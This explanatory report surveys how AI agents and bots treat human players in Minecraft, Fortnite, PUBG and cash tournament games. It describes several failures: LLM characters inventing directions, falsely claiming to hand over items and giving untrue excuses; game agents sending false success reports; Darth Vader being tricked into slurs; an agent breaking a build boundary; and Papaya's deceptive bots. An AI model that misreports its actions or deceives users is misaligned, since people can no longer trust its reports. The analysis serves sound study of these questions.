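The experiment tested whether the agent stayed inside a boundary, which is only a small part of treating people well. The prompt gave the agent complete control of the zone, so if someone had built a house there, turning it into solid diamond would have counted as success.

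### Could Minecraft test whether an AI respects people?

The 2024 anecdotes led to a proposal to use Minecraft to test alignment, meaning how well an AI's behaviour matches what people want. In chess, a skilled player and an aligned one are hard to tell apart because both try to win. People on a Minecraft server don't all share a single aim, so an agent can be very good at collecting gold and still make the world miserable for the people who asked for the gold.

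Under the proposal, developers would train an agent on goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold or killing the dragon, without teaching it what people value in Minecraft. People would then play alongside it and see whether the world was still fun. If a general alignment method had worked, the agent should leave their tree houses alone without being trained specifically to do so.

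One objection to testing agents in Minecraft is that language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of good and bad behaviour in the game. An agent might behave well because it learned those examples, and then fail somewhere unfamiliar. This makes a good result less informative, but supporters reply that a bad one would still be informative, since an agent that mistreats people in a familiar game would probably do worse in a new situation.

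Another difficulty is that models identify Minecraft as a game, and friends sometimes prank each other in games. An agent that knocks down a Minecraft wall as a joke may not knock down a real one. But people who install an AI assistant to help them build probably don't want pranks, so a test could state clearly that the agent's role is to help players build, and judge it by that role.

The agents' tools also make the results harder to interpret. If an agent has a command that collects wood from anywhere, the test may measure the command more than the model. A fairer test would make the agent find and look at blocks first, as a human player does. Testers would also need to compare several players' opinions, because players can disagree about whether a building is ugly.

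Supporters disagree about whether staying inside a boundary should count as alignment. Some say it's just another rule of the game, like avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man*, and doesn't show whether the agent understands what people care about. Others say following explicit limits is one of the first things people need from an AI. The diamond-block experiment shows why both views matter. The early agent broke the boundary, but an agent that respected it perfectly could still have destroyed a house.

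A related project, EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest*, uses an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft's. It focuses on corrigibility, which includes letting people correct an AI or shut it down. EleutherAI describes the project as early-stage. The tree-house incident illustrates why corrigibility matters, because the owner could save what was left of the house only if Sonnet listened.

### Later studies with people, and worlds without them

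Recent studies involving human players have addressed different questions. *Talking-to-Build* (2025) compared a language-model interface with ordinary typed commands and asked players about their ethical concerns. It studied how people used a tool, not how an independent agent treated the players around it. Microsoft Research's *Minecraft Collaborative Quest Completion Study* (2024) had people complete quests with characters driven by language models.

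Much of the other research leaves people out. *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of how well agents explore, reports in its ethics statement that it involved no actions affecting human participants. In 2024, the company Altera's Project Sid placed large groups of language-model agents in Minecraft to study whether they would form societies, with specialised jobs, taxes and a religion. Agents that pay taxes to each other may have learned to follow a shared rule, but this doesn't show that they would notice when a person is annoyed or leave that person's house alone. The same limit applies to survival simulations in which every participant is a program.

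The four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon also had no human teammates. They warned each other of danger and recovered items after a teammate died, which a person would probably appreciate. But they sent false reports too. One agent said it was returning with twelve blaze powder, a crafting material, one second after it had burned to death while carrying the powder. Another agent's program sent a success message without checking the result, and the attempt had failed. The agents caught both errors within three minutes, but a human teammate might have acted on the false reports by then.

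The agents' instructions let them defeat the dragon in any way the rules of survival mode allowed. This was reasonable in a world without people, but on a shared server it would leave players' property unprotected, because survival mode lets a player take apart a neighbour's house.

In *EMIP*, Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026) describe a research platform that puts several people and several AI agents on the same Minecraft server, where they can talk and act at the same time. The platform filters the information each agent receives by distance and by blocks in the way, so an agent can't observe the whole map.

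EMIP also records what each agent observed and when. If an agent walled in a player who was trying to escape, researchers could check whether it had received information about the player's movements before it placed the next block. Terao and colleagues show people and agents coordinating tasks and talking over each other, but they present the platform as a tool for future experiments and don't measure how considerately the agents behave.

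## How do AI characters and teammates treat the players they are meant to serve?

Most of the recorded harm that AI characters and teammates have done to players is minor. They have claimed to hand over items they were still holding, made up directions, and repeated slurs that players tricked them into saying. There is much less evidence on whether they flatter players or persuade them to play and spend more than they want to.

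### How a conversational character is built

To build a conversational character, developers usually give a language model a written persona, a description of the game, some memory of the player and a list of actions it can take. They may also filter the model's output. Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) built two characters at Microsoft and published the full prompts in *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*.

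One of them is Elena, a warm-hearted village healer whose estranged friend, Alaric, is stuck on an island in the sky. Her main goal is to convince the player to rescue him, and under her prompt, she must not offer the player anything until they agree. This is ordinary for a quest-giver, but a designer could give an equally warm character a goal that is bad for the player.

The model also depends on the developers' description of what is happening in the game, and it may guess at anything the description leaves out.

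AI characters can cause problems by remembering too little or too much. The AI characters that creators can add to Fortnite forget everything at the end of each round, according to Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. A character could therefore promise a player a reward for the next round and then forget it. A character with a longer memory may keep personal details that a player mentioned in passing.

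A command that the model writes, such as one to drop an item, can fail. In an earlier system that Rao and colleagues built on, the model got no feedback about such failures, so a character would say it had given the player an item when it hadn't. They reduced this problem by reporting each command's success or failure to the model before it wrote its next reply.

Filters can check what the player says, what the character says, or both. Rao and colleagues added no filters because they assumed the game's setting would keep the conversation clean enough for an experiment. As far as they knew, none of their participants encountered harmful language. But these were volunteers taking part during working hours, and the public is much more likely to test a character's limits.

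### The Microsoft quest study

Rao and colleagues asked 28 corporate employees to complete a quest with Elena and Alaric, two characters that ran on GPT-4. Each person had 30 minutes and had to learn the steps by talking to the characters. The players needed to gather materials, build a path to the island, fight off spiders, find Alaric, and bring him a sword from a chest guarded by zombies.

All 28 players spoke to Elena, 24 collected materials, 18 built the path, 13 found Alaric, and 7 returned the sword. Many who dropped out lacked the time, skill or enthusiasm to continue, but some gave up because they couldn't get Elena to help as much as they had hoped. Nobody attempted the quest without the characters, so the 25% completion rate doesn't show whether the characters made the quest easier or harder.

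The characters were most useful as guides for beginners. When one player wanted it to be daytime, Elena suggested a server command. When the player explained that they were in survival mode, she suggested sleeping in a bed instead. Players also helped the characters, which Rao and colleagues had not expected. Alaric got stuck in a pit and asked for blocks to step on, and several players warned the characters about monsters they hadn't noticed.

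More seriously, the characters were often confidently wrong. Alaric told a player "I'm right next to you now!" when he was somewhere else. Elena denied being attacked by a spider after the player had seen a message saying it had killed her. In another conversation, Alaric said he couldn't see the player but gave directions that mentioned a tree with vines and a stone tower. Rao and colleagues say the model made up the directions.

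Part of the design probably encouraged this. After every six turns of conversation, the software prompted GPT-4 to write a short-term goal to keep the character focused on the quest. Just before Alaric gave the false directions, GPT-4 had given him the goal of describing landmarks. He had no information about landmarks, so he could meet the goal only by inventing some.

Alaric also had trouble keeping a promise. He had offered a netherite sword, one of the best weapons in Minecraft, in exchange for his lost diamond sword. When a player brought him the diamond sword, he said he was handing over the reward, but the player pointed out that he was still holding the netherite sword. Alaric apologised, but said he had already dropped it and told the player to check their inventory and the ground. The player insisted that the sword was in his hand, and he then admitted that he must have made a mistake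 and tried again.

This was probably a failed command rather than an attempt to cheat the player. But a human who behaved this way would seem dishonest, and a less observant player might have gone looking for the sword.

The characters' excuses could be false too. Elena once listed her own inventory when the player had asked about a chest. When the player objected, she said she must have been looking at the wrong chest. Rao and colleagues present this as a good way to handle an error, and players reported that such replies made mistakes easier to accept and encouraged them to keep talking. It is also concerning because the explanation was untrue and the player had no way of knowing. Cicero's explanation for attacking Russia raised a similar doubt.

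In the survey afterwards, 88% of players said they'd had fun and 65% said they would play again, but only 44% rated the experience above average. Their main complaint was that the characters didn't understand their surroundings. Some also disliked the delay before each reply.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 received only text and very little information about the game, whereas developers can now give a character much more. Newer models still make false reports, though. The agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, for example, made false reports to each other. The larger tests with human players since then, such as those for PUBG Ally, have mostly measured whether people like an AI companion.

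### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its shooter Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players could recruit him to their squad and speak to him, and he replied in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his lines.

Epic told Game File (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*) that it used instructions and filters to prevent responses that broke its rules or could harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found that the prohibited subjects included romance, politics, negative body image and child exploitation.

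The safeguards failed within 90 minutes of the update going live, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). By then, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what he ate, and he repeated the swear word as he scolded her for using it. About 40 minutes later, another user showed that Vader could be tricked into using a homophobic slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes further clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

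Epic announced at 11:19 am that it had fixed the swearing. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, it said it had done so within 30 minutes of the incident in the game. Epic responded separately to the slur, saying that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had changed the game so he wouldn't answer that way again. This suggests that Epic was blocking particular responses as players found them.

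The clips show why such a character is hard to filter. PC Gamer suspects that the player who obtained the slur had asked about British slang for cigarettes, in which case the word would have had an innocent meaning. Vader's swearing came in a sentence that condemned swearing. A simple list of banned words would have caught both. But players also got Vader to say joke names that look harmless in writing and sound obscene when spoken, which a text-only filter could miss.

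Most of the people in these clips wanted Vader to misbehave and found it funny, so he did them little harm, but a squadmate who had not joined in would hear the same slur. Epic said that if a player kept trying to make Vader break his instructions, he would eventually leave the squad, and that player couldn't recruit him again during the session. The other squad members would also lose him as a teammate when he left.

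### The rules that followed

A few weeks later, in *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025), Epic Games promised to share the technology behind Vader, and what it had learned from him, with people who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. Creators could start experimenting with AI characters in April 2026, and Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) set July 30 as the date they could start releasing islands with those characters to players.

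Epic Games introduced specific rules for these characters on 16 April 2026. Its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbids creators from making characters that give medical or mental health guidance or act as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. Creators also can't design a character to get around Epic's content restrictions, and its persona must suit the island's age rating. Penalties go up to an account ban.

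Some older rules also apply, including one that creators must not mislead players. Epic's guide to personas gives the example of a character that claims to be recording someone's voice, which the system can't do. Epic treats this as a lie to the player, who might believe it, even though a villain could plausibly say it as part of a story.

Epic also places its own filters on top of the model. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that if a player mentions thoughts of self-harm, the character directs them to professional help. Players can report anything a character says, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. Epic otherwise keeps no transcripts.

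Roblox, another platform where users create games, similarly tells creators in *Generative AI* to follow its community standards and be transparent with users. If they use Roblox's own AI tools, the company checks the model's inputs and outputs and withholds anything that breaks the standards.

These rules cover what creators may build and what characters may say, but not how well the filters work. Neither the rules nor Epic's guides for creators give the rate at which its characters produce forbidden responses, so there is no public rate to compare with Vader's first morning.

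### PUBG Ally

Krafton's PUBG Ally is an AI teammate for PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooter in which players search for weapons and try to be the last ones alive. The game also uses AI opponents. Krafton opened Ally to the public for about two weeks from 17 June 2026, in a mode called Ally Duo. Players had to accept a separate notice before playing with it.

In NVIDIA's *Q&A*, two members of the Krafton team explain how the company's AI character works. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text, and a 2-billion-parameter language model generates the character's dialogue and action requests. Both run on the player's computer because replies from a larger model on a remote server often arrived too late. A behaviour tree handles the fast reactions.

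This division could lead to broken promises. For example, the language model might tell a player that Ally will cover the door, and the behaviour tree might then send Ally after an enemy in the other direction. Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, said in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* that stopping Ally's speech and actions from conflicting was the hardest technical problem. Krafton also runs automatic checks that the two are consistent.

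Ally has tools that address the problem that made Elena and Alaric so unreliable. Before it makes a claim about the match, it can use them to check its health, its ammunition, nearby items and the combat situation, all reported in plain text. Krafton taught it to check again instead of relying on earlier readings. To do this, the team gave a larger model a detailed description of the game and of Ally's abilities, then trained Ally's small model on the larger one's responses, which included examples of admitting what Ally couldn't do.

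Krafton also limited Ally to one map, Sanhok, and specified which items it could use, which it could recognise but not use, and which did not exist there.

To train and test Ally, Krafton rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 players complete about 40,000 matches with it. The company first scored each version by adding up measurements of its dialogue and actions, with a weight for each:

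Score = Σ w_k · x_k

Here x_k is a measurement, such as how well Ally carried out requests, and w_k is how much it counts. Suppose version A scores 9 for dialogue and 5 for action, and version B scores 6 and 7. If both measurements have a weight of 0.5, A wins by 7 to 6.5. If dialogue counts for 0.3 and action for 0.7, B wins by 6.7 to 6.2. (These numbers are invented.)

The testers' rankings differed significantly from those Krafton's formula predicted, so the team adjusted the weights to match what players valued. This is good evidence that developers can't define a good teammate without asking people. The final score therefore reflects what players liked, and may miss problems they didn't notice.

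Krafton's account of the benefits relies largely on anecdotes. One player asked Ally to look out for a Beryl rifle, and in later matches Ally found it without a reminder. Another mentioned their name once, and Ally used it in the next match. The team says such moments made players treat Ally as an ongoing teammate.

There is little outside evidence to compare with this. Allan (2026), in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'*, reports that many players were sceptical when the beta launched, but their expectations are weak evidence of how Ally treated anyone.

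There is little public evidence on the live release. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was due to discuss lessons from it at the AI and Games Conference on 10 November 2026, but the abstract, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), contains no results. The two interviews give no figures for how often Ally gave players false information, ignored a request or failed to do what it had said it would.

Krafton may also use Ally more widely. The head of its game AI research told reporters in July that players dislike bots that play too well, according to *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (곽, 2026). He said the company was developing versions of Ally ranging from a basic stand-in, for when there aren't enough players, to a teammate as skilled as a human.

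### Flattery, persuasion and children

A polite character can still treat a player badly, and the best-documented example is false help. In the Microsoft transcripts, characters invent directions and falsely claim to have handed over items. Rao and colleagues published selected conversations and did not count the errors, so the transcripts don't show how common this was.

AI companions could plausibly flatter players, but there is no direct evidence of this from these games. Developers who tune a companion to players' ratings may end up rewarding it for praising bad decisions. In a shooter, a player who keeps dying will probably notice that the advice was poor, which limits the problem. The risk seems greater when a companion's job is partly emotional. The instructions for *LeagueBot* (2026), a voice companion for beginners at the competitive game League of Legends, tell it to focus on strategy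 and emotional support and to act as "a teammate, not a coach". A supportive teammate might let mistakes pass that a coach would be expected to point out.

AI characters can try to persuade players. When some players in the Microsoft study were reluctant to help Alaric, Elena gave more arguments or offered a reward. When one player asked for payment, she offered an iron pickaxe and a Potion of Slowness, and said these could be "very useful". In Minecraft, that potion slows whoever it affects, so it is useful mainly against enemies. The study did not measure whether her arguments changed anyone's mind, and persuading a player to start a quest is part of the game.

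Persuading someone to keep playing when they want to stop would be different. Epic pays eligible creators according to engagement with their islands, which gives them a reason to keep people there. One of Epic's sample characters, Mr. Buttons, tries to convince players to press a button, and the guide suggests adding a response for when someone tries to leave the room without pressing it. The joke is harmless, but a creator could use the same technique to make a character plead with a child who is about to log off. The rules for AI characters don't mention this. The general rule against misleading players would cover a character that lied about what the player would lose by leaving, but probably not one that only begged.

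Players have some protection against sales pressure. A December 2025 rule, recorded in Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026), sets requirements for direct prompts to purchase and would presumably apply if a character told a player to buy something. None of these sources documents an AI character talking a player into spending money. In one popular clip, Vader instead dismissed an officially licensed Jeep nearby, telling a player that he saw little purpose in it and that the Force was far more powerful.

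Children's exposure to offensive speech is a real concern because Vader swore in a game that many children play. Disney published a statement from James Earl Jones's family, who said he had wanted "fans of all ages" to keep experiencing Vader's voice. Epic had required a parent's consent before children could access the character, and it now has a parental control for all its AI features. These measures probably reduced the number of children who heard the worst remarks in the game, but they didn't affect the clips that spread on social media. None of the reports estimates how many children heard the remarks.

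Subtler harms to children would be harder to detect. A child may be less likely than an adult to realise that a character's affection comes from a prompt, and Epic's ban on romantic companions covers only one kind of attachment. Epic protects children's privacy by not keeping ordinary transcripts, but this also means it has a log to examine only when somebody makes a report. Players are likely to report a slur but much less likely to report a character for being too nice to them or asking them to stay a little longer.

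## How have bots been used to take money or resources from human players?

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, offers mobile games such as solitaire and bingo in which people compete for cash. It told customers that they were playing other people, but from 2019 until late 2023 it also entered bots and controlled their scores. A rival, Skillz, sued it for false advertising and won.

Players run bots to gather goods in online worlds or to win money at poker. Bots that fill empty player slots don't always take anything from the people who meet them. The developer of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds added weak bots to help beginners, and people who met them seem to have played more.

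### How Papaya's bots worked

A cash tournament needs enough players of similar skill available at the same time, which the industry calls liquidity. Skillz launched the first cash tournament platform in 2012 and mostly offers contests between two people. Papaya entered the market in 2019 with tournaments for up to 20 people, so it needed more players for each one while it still had few customers.

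Judge Cote (2025) explains in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al* that Papaya used two types of bots. One type, liquidity bots, filled empty places so that tournaments could finish quickly. Papaya wrote in an internal document that people could then use their winnings to enter more tournaments.

Papaya used tailored bots to decide the result. It chose the rank at which it wanted a person to finish, made every other participant a bot, and controlled the bots' scores to produce that rank. For example, to make someone with 8,000 points come third, it could give two bots more than 8,000 points and the rest fewer. If the person had scored 9,000, Papaya could have raised those two bots' scores above 9,000.

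Neither type of bot played the games. Tushnet (2026), in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, quotes the judge's finding that the bots "were not artificially intelligent players". They were scores that Papaya's algorithms assigned, with usernames and profiles that made them look like customers. Papaya intended its bots to exploit players, whereas GT Sophy's designers had to stop it from using tactics they had never intended.

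Papaya could also use tailored bots to let someone on a losing streak win, so that they would keep entering tournaments. The person received a real prize, but also a false impression of their chances in the next tournament they paid to enter.

Papaya hosted about 2.6 billion tournaments between 2021 and 2024, and tailored bots operated in more than 630 million of them (roughly a quarter). The platform had over 13 million bot participants and about 11 million human ones. More than half of the people played in at least one tournament with tailored bots designed to make them lose, and more than 7.3 million played in at least one with bots designed to make them win.

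Papaya used bots most heavily at first, about 90% of the time in 2021. Just before it stopped, it used them in about half of its cash tournaments. These figures come from trial evidence that the judge read in the light most favourable to Skillz, but Papaya did not dispute that it had used both types of bots.

### How the operator profited

Papaya advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but it paid customers only about $2 billion. The remaining $4.7 billion was not all profit, because the bots that "won" prizes had not paid to enter.

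If five people each pay $10 to compete for a $40 prize, the operator collects $50 and keeps $10, no matter who wins.

Now suppose one person pays $10 to play against four bots for the same prize. The operator pays out only if the person wins, which happens with probability p:

Operator's average profit = $10 − $40 × p

The operator breaks even when the person wins 25% of the time, and profits on average when they win less often. In a fair contest between five equal players, each would win 20% of the time and the operator would make $2 per person, the same as it would with five human players. Its average profit rises to $6 if it lets the person win only 10% of the time, but it loses $6 on average if they win 40% of the time.

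An operator has no stake in who wins a match between people, but when it enters a bot, it gains if the person loses and can decide how often that happens. Papaya nevertheless advertised that it had "no vested interest" in who won.

Papaya defended this statement by arguing that it made less money in sessions with bots, because bots pay no entry fees. Its experts also concluded that people had received more prize money in total because of the bots. Both claims could be true. In the example, the operator earns $10 from a tournament with five people but only $2 from one person playing against fairly set bots. But if the other four people aren't available, without bots there may be no tournament and no income. People could also win more in total because they entered more tournaments, in which case they paid more in fees too.

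### What Papaya told its customers

Some players suspected that their opponents weren't real and asked Papaya. Cote describes more than 200 replies in which Papaya told them it did not use bots. The company closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. Its chief technology officer said one of them "smells like trouble". Papaya also had a policy of removing posts in its Facebook group that mentioned bots.

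As complaints grew, Papaya's executives changed the bots so that fewer people would notice them. One employee accepted that the company needed bots but wrote that their winning margins should be "smaller and less obvious to our players".

The denials were false statements about the terms of the game. A company witness called them a mistake by an outside customer-support firm. Papaya's executives did not confirm this, invoking their right to remain silent when Skillz's lawyers questioned them. After the trial, the judge concluded that the executives had directed the denials.

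Papaya also argued that bots are so common in the industry that customers fully expect them. Andreas Groehn, an economist working for Skillz, surveyed 400 people who had played at least one of four games from the two companies. After watching a Papaya advertisement, 45.8% thought the game used only human players, and 60% thought so after reading a description drawn from Papaya's own statements. Many people had evidently not expected bots, though a sizeable minority may have.

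In a second survey, of 500 people, Groehn asked how they would react if they learned that some opponents they had thought were human were bots. Of those asked whether they would stop playing, 66.8% said this was likely or very likely. But 54.8% gave the same answer about having to wait an hour for their results, so the share was only about 12 percentage points higher for bots than for a long wait. Papaya objected that the question measured people's anger at being deceived rather than their dislike of bots. That criticism is reasonable if the aim is to predict how people would react to bots they had known about from the start, but it matters less in judging Papaya, which had kept its bots secret.

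### The verdict and the judgment

On 23 April 2026, a jury found Papaya liable and awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. In late July, the judge ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in unjust profits. PocketGamer.biz's *Court orders Papaya Gaming to pay Skillz $719m in false advertising case* reports that this replaced the jury's award. The judge also awarded about $10.1 million in legal fees.

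The $719 million was an estimate by another Skillz expert, Jim Bergman, of the extra profit Papaya made by using bots. He found that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying user at a similar stage of growth. He divided Papaya's yearly revenue growth by 2.10 to estimate how fast it would have grown without bots. Growth of 84%, for example, would become 40%.

Papaya objected that it might have attracted customers more cheaply for reasons other than the bots, such as a better interface or loyalty programme. The judge said Papaya had not identified any factor that would materially change the result, and left the jury to weigh the point. The estimate attributes the whole difference in costs to the bots, so it is only a rough measure of what Papaya gained, and it does not measure what players lost.

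The bots also had a lasting effect on competition. According to Tushnet, Skillz's revenue fell from $384 million to $152 million in two years while Papaya's rose from $163 million to $461 million. When Papaya turned the bots off, it ran only about 20% fewer tournaments, according to its own expert. By then it had enough real customers to fill most of them.

The judgment compensates Skillz, not the people who paid to play against bots. Players brought a separate class action, which Papaya agreed to settle for $15 million, according to ClassAction.org's *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots*. The court scheduled a final approval hearing for 2 March 2026. Split equally among 11 million people, $15 million would be less than $1.40 each, but only those who filed valid claims would receive a share.

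### Why the judge did not ban bots

Skillz also asked the judge to forbid Papaya from using bots. She refused because the case was about false advertising, not the use of bots as such. The ruling does not prevent a company from filling its games with bots if it describes them truthfully.

A company like Papaya, however, might not have been able to operate honestly. The judge accepted evidence that payment processors and others would not have worked with Papaya if it had told the truth, and that customers would not have wanted to play against bots. Papaya had not mentioned the bots when it certified to app stores and payment processors that its games were unlikely to count as gambling under federal law and most state laws.

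The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* that, under New York law, a game is a contest of chance if chance affects the outcome to a material degree, even if skill matters too. Skillz alleged that when an operator controls whether its own bots win, it acts like the house in a casino and adds an element that players can't overcome through skill. Perkins Coie writes that the jury accepted this theory, but that probably overstates the verdict, because the jury decided claims about deceptive marketing and did not have to decide whether the games were illegal gambling.

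Skillz also asked that, for six months, players see a notice about the bots, the denials and the verdict before playing a Papaya game. The judge refused this as well. Papaya had removed its bots more than two years earlier, and it wasn't clear how many current players had seen the false advertising. The notice would also have promoted Skillz over Papaya's other competitors.

Papaya said it would appeal. CTech's *Papaya creates $100 million safety net while appealing $719 million Skillz ruling* reported in August that the process could take several years. An Israeli court temporarily protected the company from its creditors, and Papaya asked a US bankruptcy court to recognise the Israeli case.

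Judge Mary Walrath ruled on 23 October that Papaya could make only certain routine payments from its US accounts, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). She found that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial without telling the New York court, which was considering whether to freeze Papaya's assets. Papaya's creditors were due to vote on a repayment plan on 8 November.

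### The AviaGames case

Skillz had already sued another competitor, AviaGames, which offers cash games such as Solitaire Clash and Bingo Clash. In February 2024, a California jury awarded Skillz $42.9 million, according to Law360's *Pandolfi et al v. AviaGames, Inc. et al*. That verdict was for patent infringement, so it did not establish that AviaGames had deceived anyone with bots.

Players filed a proposed class action against AviaGames in November 2023. *AviaGames Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots* summarises their claim that the company matched them with bots while advertising human opponents. At the time of the patent verdict, AviaGames was also under criminal investigation over its alleged use of bots.

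*skillz ceo says company isnt done fighting bots in mobile gaming* (sonicgame.netlify.app) reports that Skillz's chief executive, Andrew Paradise, said evidence in the patent case showed AviaGames using "cucumbers" and "guides" as code names for bots. Skillz competes with AviaGames and won money from it, so his account is weaker evidence than Papaya's own documents. The two companies later settled, and AviaGames agreed to pay Skillz licensing royalties.

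Papaya similarly accused Skillz of falsely advertising how it matched players and kept bots off its platform. Skillz won on those claims in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025), the court ruled that Papaya had not shown that Skillz's statements caused it any loss or other injury.

### Weak bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

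PUBG's developer added bots for a different reason, to give beginners easier targets. GamesRadar's *PUBG adds bots to help new players not just die immediately* reports that the developer told players in a 2020 letter that more and more beginners were dying early without damaging anyone. These bots came years before PUBG Ally, the AI teammate.

The developer added the bots to the PC version in May 2020, but only in matches that didn't affect players' competitive rank. Consoles already had them, and DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games* describes complaints about console matches where as many as 80% of the participants were bots. The developer said this was an unintended result of how it sorted players by skill and set the number of bots in each match.

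Yang, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, studied how the bots affected people's play by following 3,798 people on the PC version for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They compared people who entered matches that included bots with people who played only against humans.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. As an invented example, suppose people who met bots went from 10 minutes of play a week to 16, while the others went from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 4 minutes, because the first group's play rose by 6 minutes and the second group's by 2. In simplified form, the model is:

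log(y_it) = β · AI_it + X_it + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is how much player i played in week t, and AI_it changes from 0 to 1 when that player first enters a match with bots. X_it stands for other measured factors, α_i for the player's usual level of play, δ_t for anything that affected everyone that week, and ε_it for unexplained variation. β is the estimated effect of meeting bots.

*Fake it until they make it* (2026), George Mason University's account of the research, reports that people who met bots spent 49.3% more time playing each week and 27.7% more time playing with friends. The researchers argue that the bots made people feel more capable and more useful to their teams. The effects were stronger for novices, though experienced players also played more.

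### How much did the PUBG bots change?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method of calculation. Many people didn't play at all in a given week, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual solution is to add a small amount before taking the logarithm, but this makes percentage changes unreliable. *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* acknowledges this problem and reports two alternatives: a Poisson model, which can handle zeros, and an analysis in the original units.

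| Weekly outcome | Headline estimate | Poisson model | Original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | +16.7% | +78.1% | +0.25 matches |
| Matches with friends | +8.8% | +82.9% | +0.13 matches |
| Time playing | +49.3% | not given | +2.5 minutes |
| Time with friends | +27.7% | not given | +1.5 minutes |

All the estimates point in the same direction, but an increase of about 50% in playing time sounds much larger than two and a half minutes a week, or one extra match a month. The average is low because it includes weeks when people did not play.

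The researchers could not assign people to the two groups at random, and those who met bots had already been playing about a third more than those who did not. Comparing only people with similar histories still gave an estimated 45% increase in playing time.

People can meet a bot only in a week when they play, and the more they play, the more chances they have to meet one. Some of the apparent effect of meeting bots may therefore arise because playing more leads people to meet them. The share of matches that people played with friends rose by about 33 percentage points in the week they first met bots, but was only 8 to 11 points higher in the following weeks. Part of the first-week jump probably occurred because everyone in the group necessarily played that week, so the smaller later increase is better evidence of a lasting effect.

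The researchers found that people's earlier play did not consistently predict who would enter matches with bots, or when, but their interviews suggest that choice played some part. One person said they liked "jumping into AI matches" after a frustrating run, and another preferred such matches when playing with friends. If people chose bot matches because they wanted a relaxed game with friends, the bots may account for less of the extra time they spent together.

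SlashGear's *PUBG On PC Adds Bots To Help Newbies Despite Controversy* reports that the PC update that introduced bots also added a ranked mode and changed the weapons. The COVID-19 pandemic was also keeping people at home at around the same time. When the researchers controlled for the number of US cases, their estimate for playing time fell from 49.3% to 28.4%. That version didn't adjust separately for each week, so it isn't clearly the better estimate, but the drop shows that the result depends on which controls are used.

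The explanation based on confidence is also less certain than the increase in play. Across the whole sample, the researchers measured confidence only indirectly, by the average distance at which people eliminated opponents, and measured responsibility to the team by counting assists. Both measures could rise because weak bots are easier to hit. Interviews with ten players support the explanation, but that is too few people to show how common the feeling was.

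### Did PUBG's players know?

Players knew from the developer's announcement that some matches contained bots, but they usually couldn't tell which opponents were bots during a match. They could find out afterwards from the match records. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* also reports that people who wanted only human opponents could choose other modes.

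The benefit may depend on players not being sure whether their opponent is a bot. Yang told George Mason University that beating an AI may feel less valuable if it is obviously artificial. The bots therefore encourage people partly by letting them mistake an easy win for a hard one. Papaya's tailored wins relied on a similar mistake. Both companies had an interest in keeping people playing.

But PUBG's players did not stake money against opponents whose scores the operator had fixed, and they could check the records. A PUBG novice who overestimates their skill may have a disappointing next match, whereas a Papaya customer who did so might pay another entry fee. Still, more time in a game isn't necessarily good for the player, and the study did not measure whether people were glad to have spent it. Beginners might also leave if bots beat them instead of losing to them.

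### Farming bots in online worlds

Players can run bots against each other without the operator's permission. In an online role-playing game, a farming bot repeats a profitable task, such as killing monsters or gathering herbs. Its owner can sell what it collects to other players for real money.

Bots most directly hurt players who want to use the same part of the world. If a valuable herb grows back every ten minutes, a bot that never leaves can collect 144 a day without attacking or even detecting anyone, and a person who walks there after work may find nothing.

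Other players lose money because bots change prices in the game's economy, even if the bots take nothing from them directly. If bots sell large quantities of herbs, the price falls, which helps players who buy herbs but hurts those who gather them to pay for equipment. If bots collect the coins that the game creates whenever a monster dies, the supply of money grows and prices tend to rise. Coins that a player has saved for months may then buy less.

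A simple script can take money or resources from human players, because its advantage comes more from running all night on many accounts at once than from intelligence. More capable agents could also do this through tasks that require planning or conversation, such as trading.

### Bots in online poker

A poker bot takes money more directly. Apart from the fee the site charges, whatever one player wins comes from the others at the table. Suppose a bot wins an average of $2 per 100 hands and plays 240 hands an hour across several tables, earning $4.80 an hour. If its owner runs 20 copies for ten hours a day, the bots take $960 a day from other players. Few of those players would notice their small share of the loss.

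A poker bot that uses only its own cards may just be a better player, though people can still object that they agreed to play other people and that the site's rules forbid such help. It is worse when several bots at one table share their hidden cards. Two such bots each know four hidden cards instead of two, and they can coordinate their bets to pressure a third player into folding.

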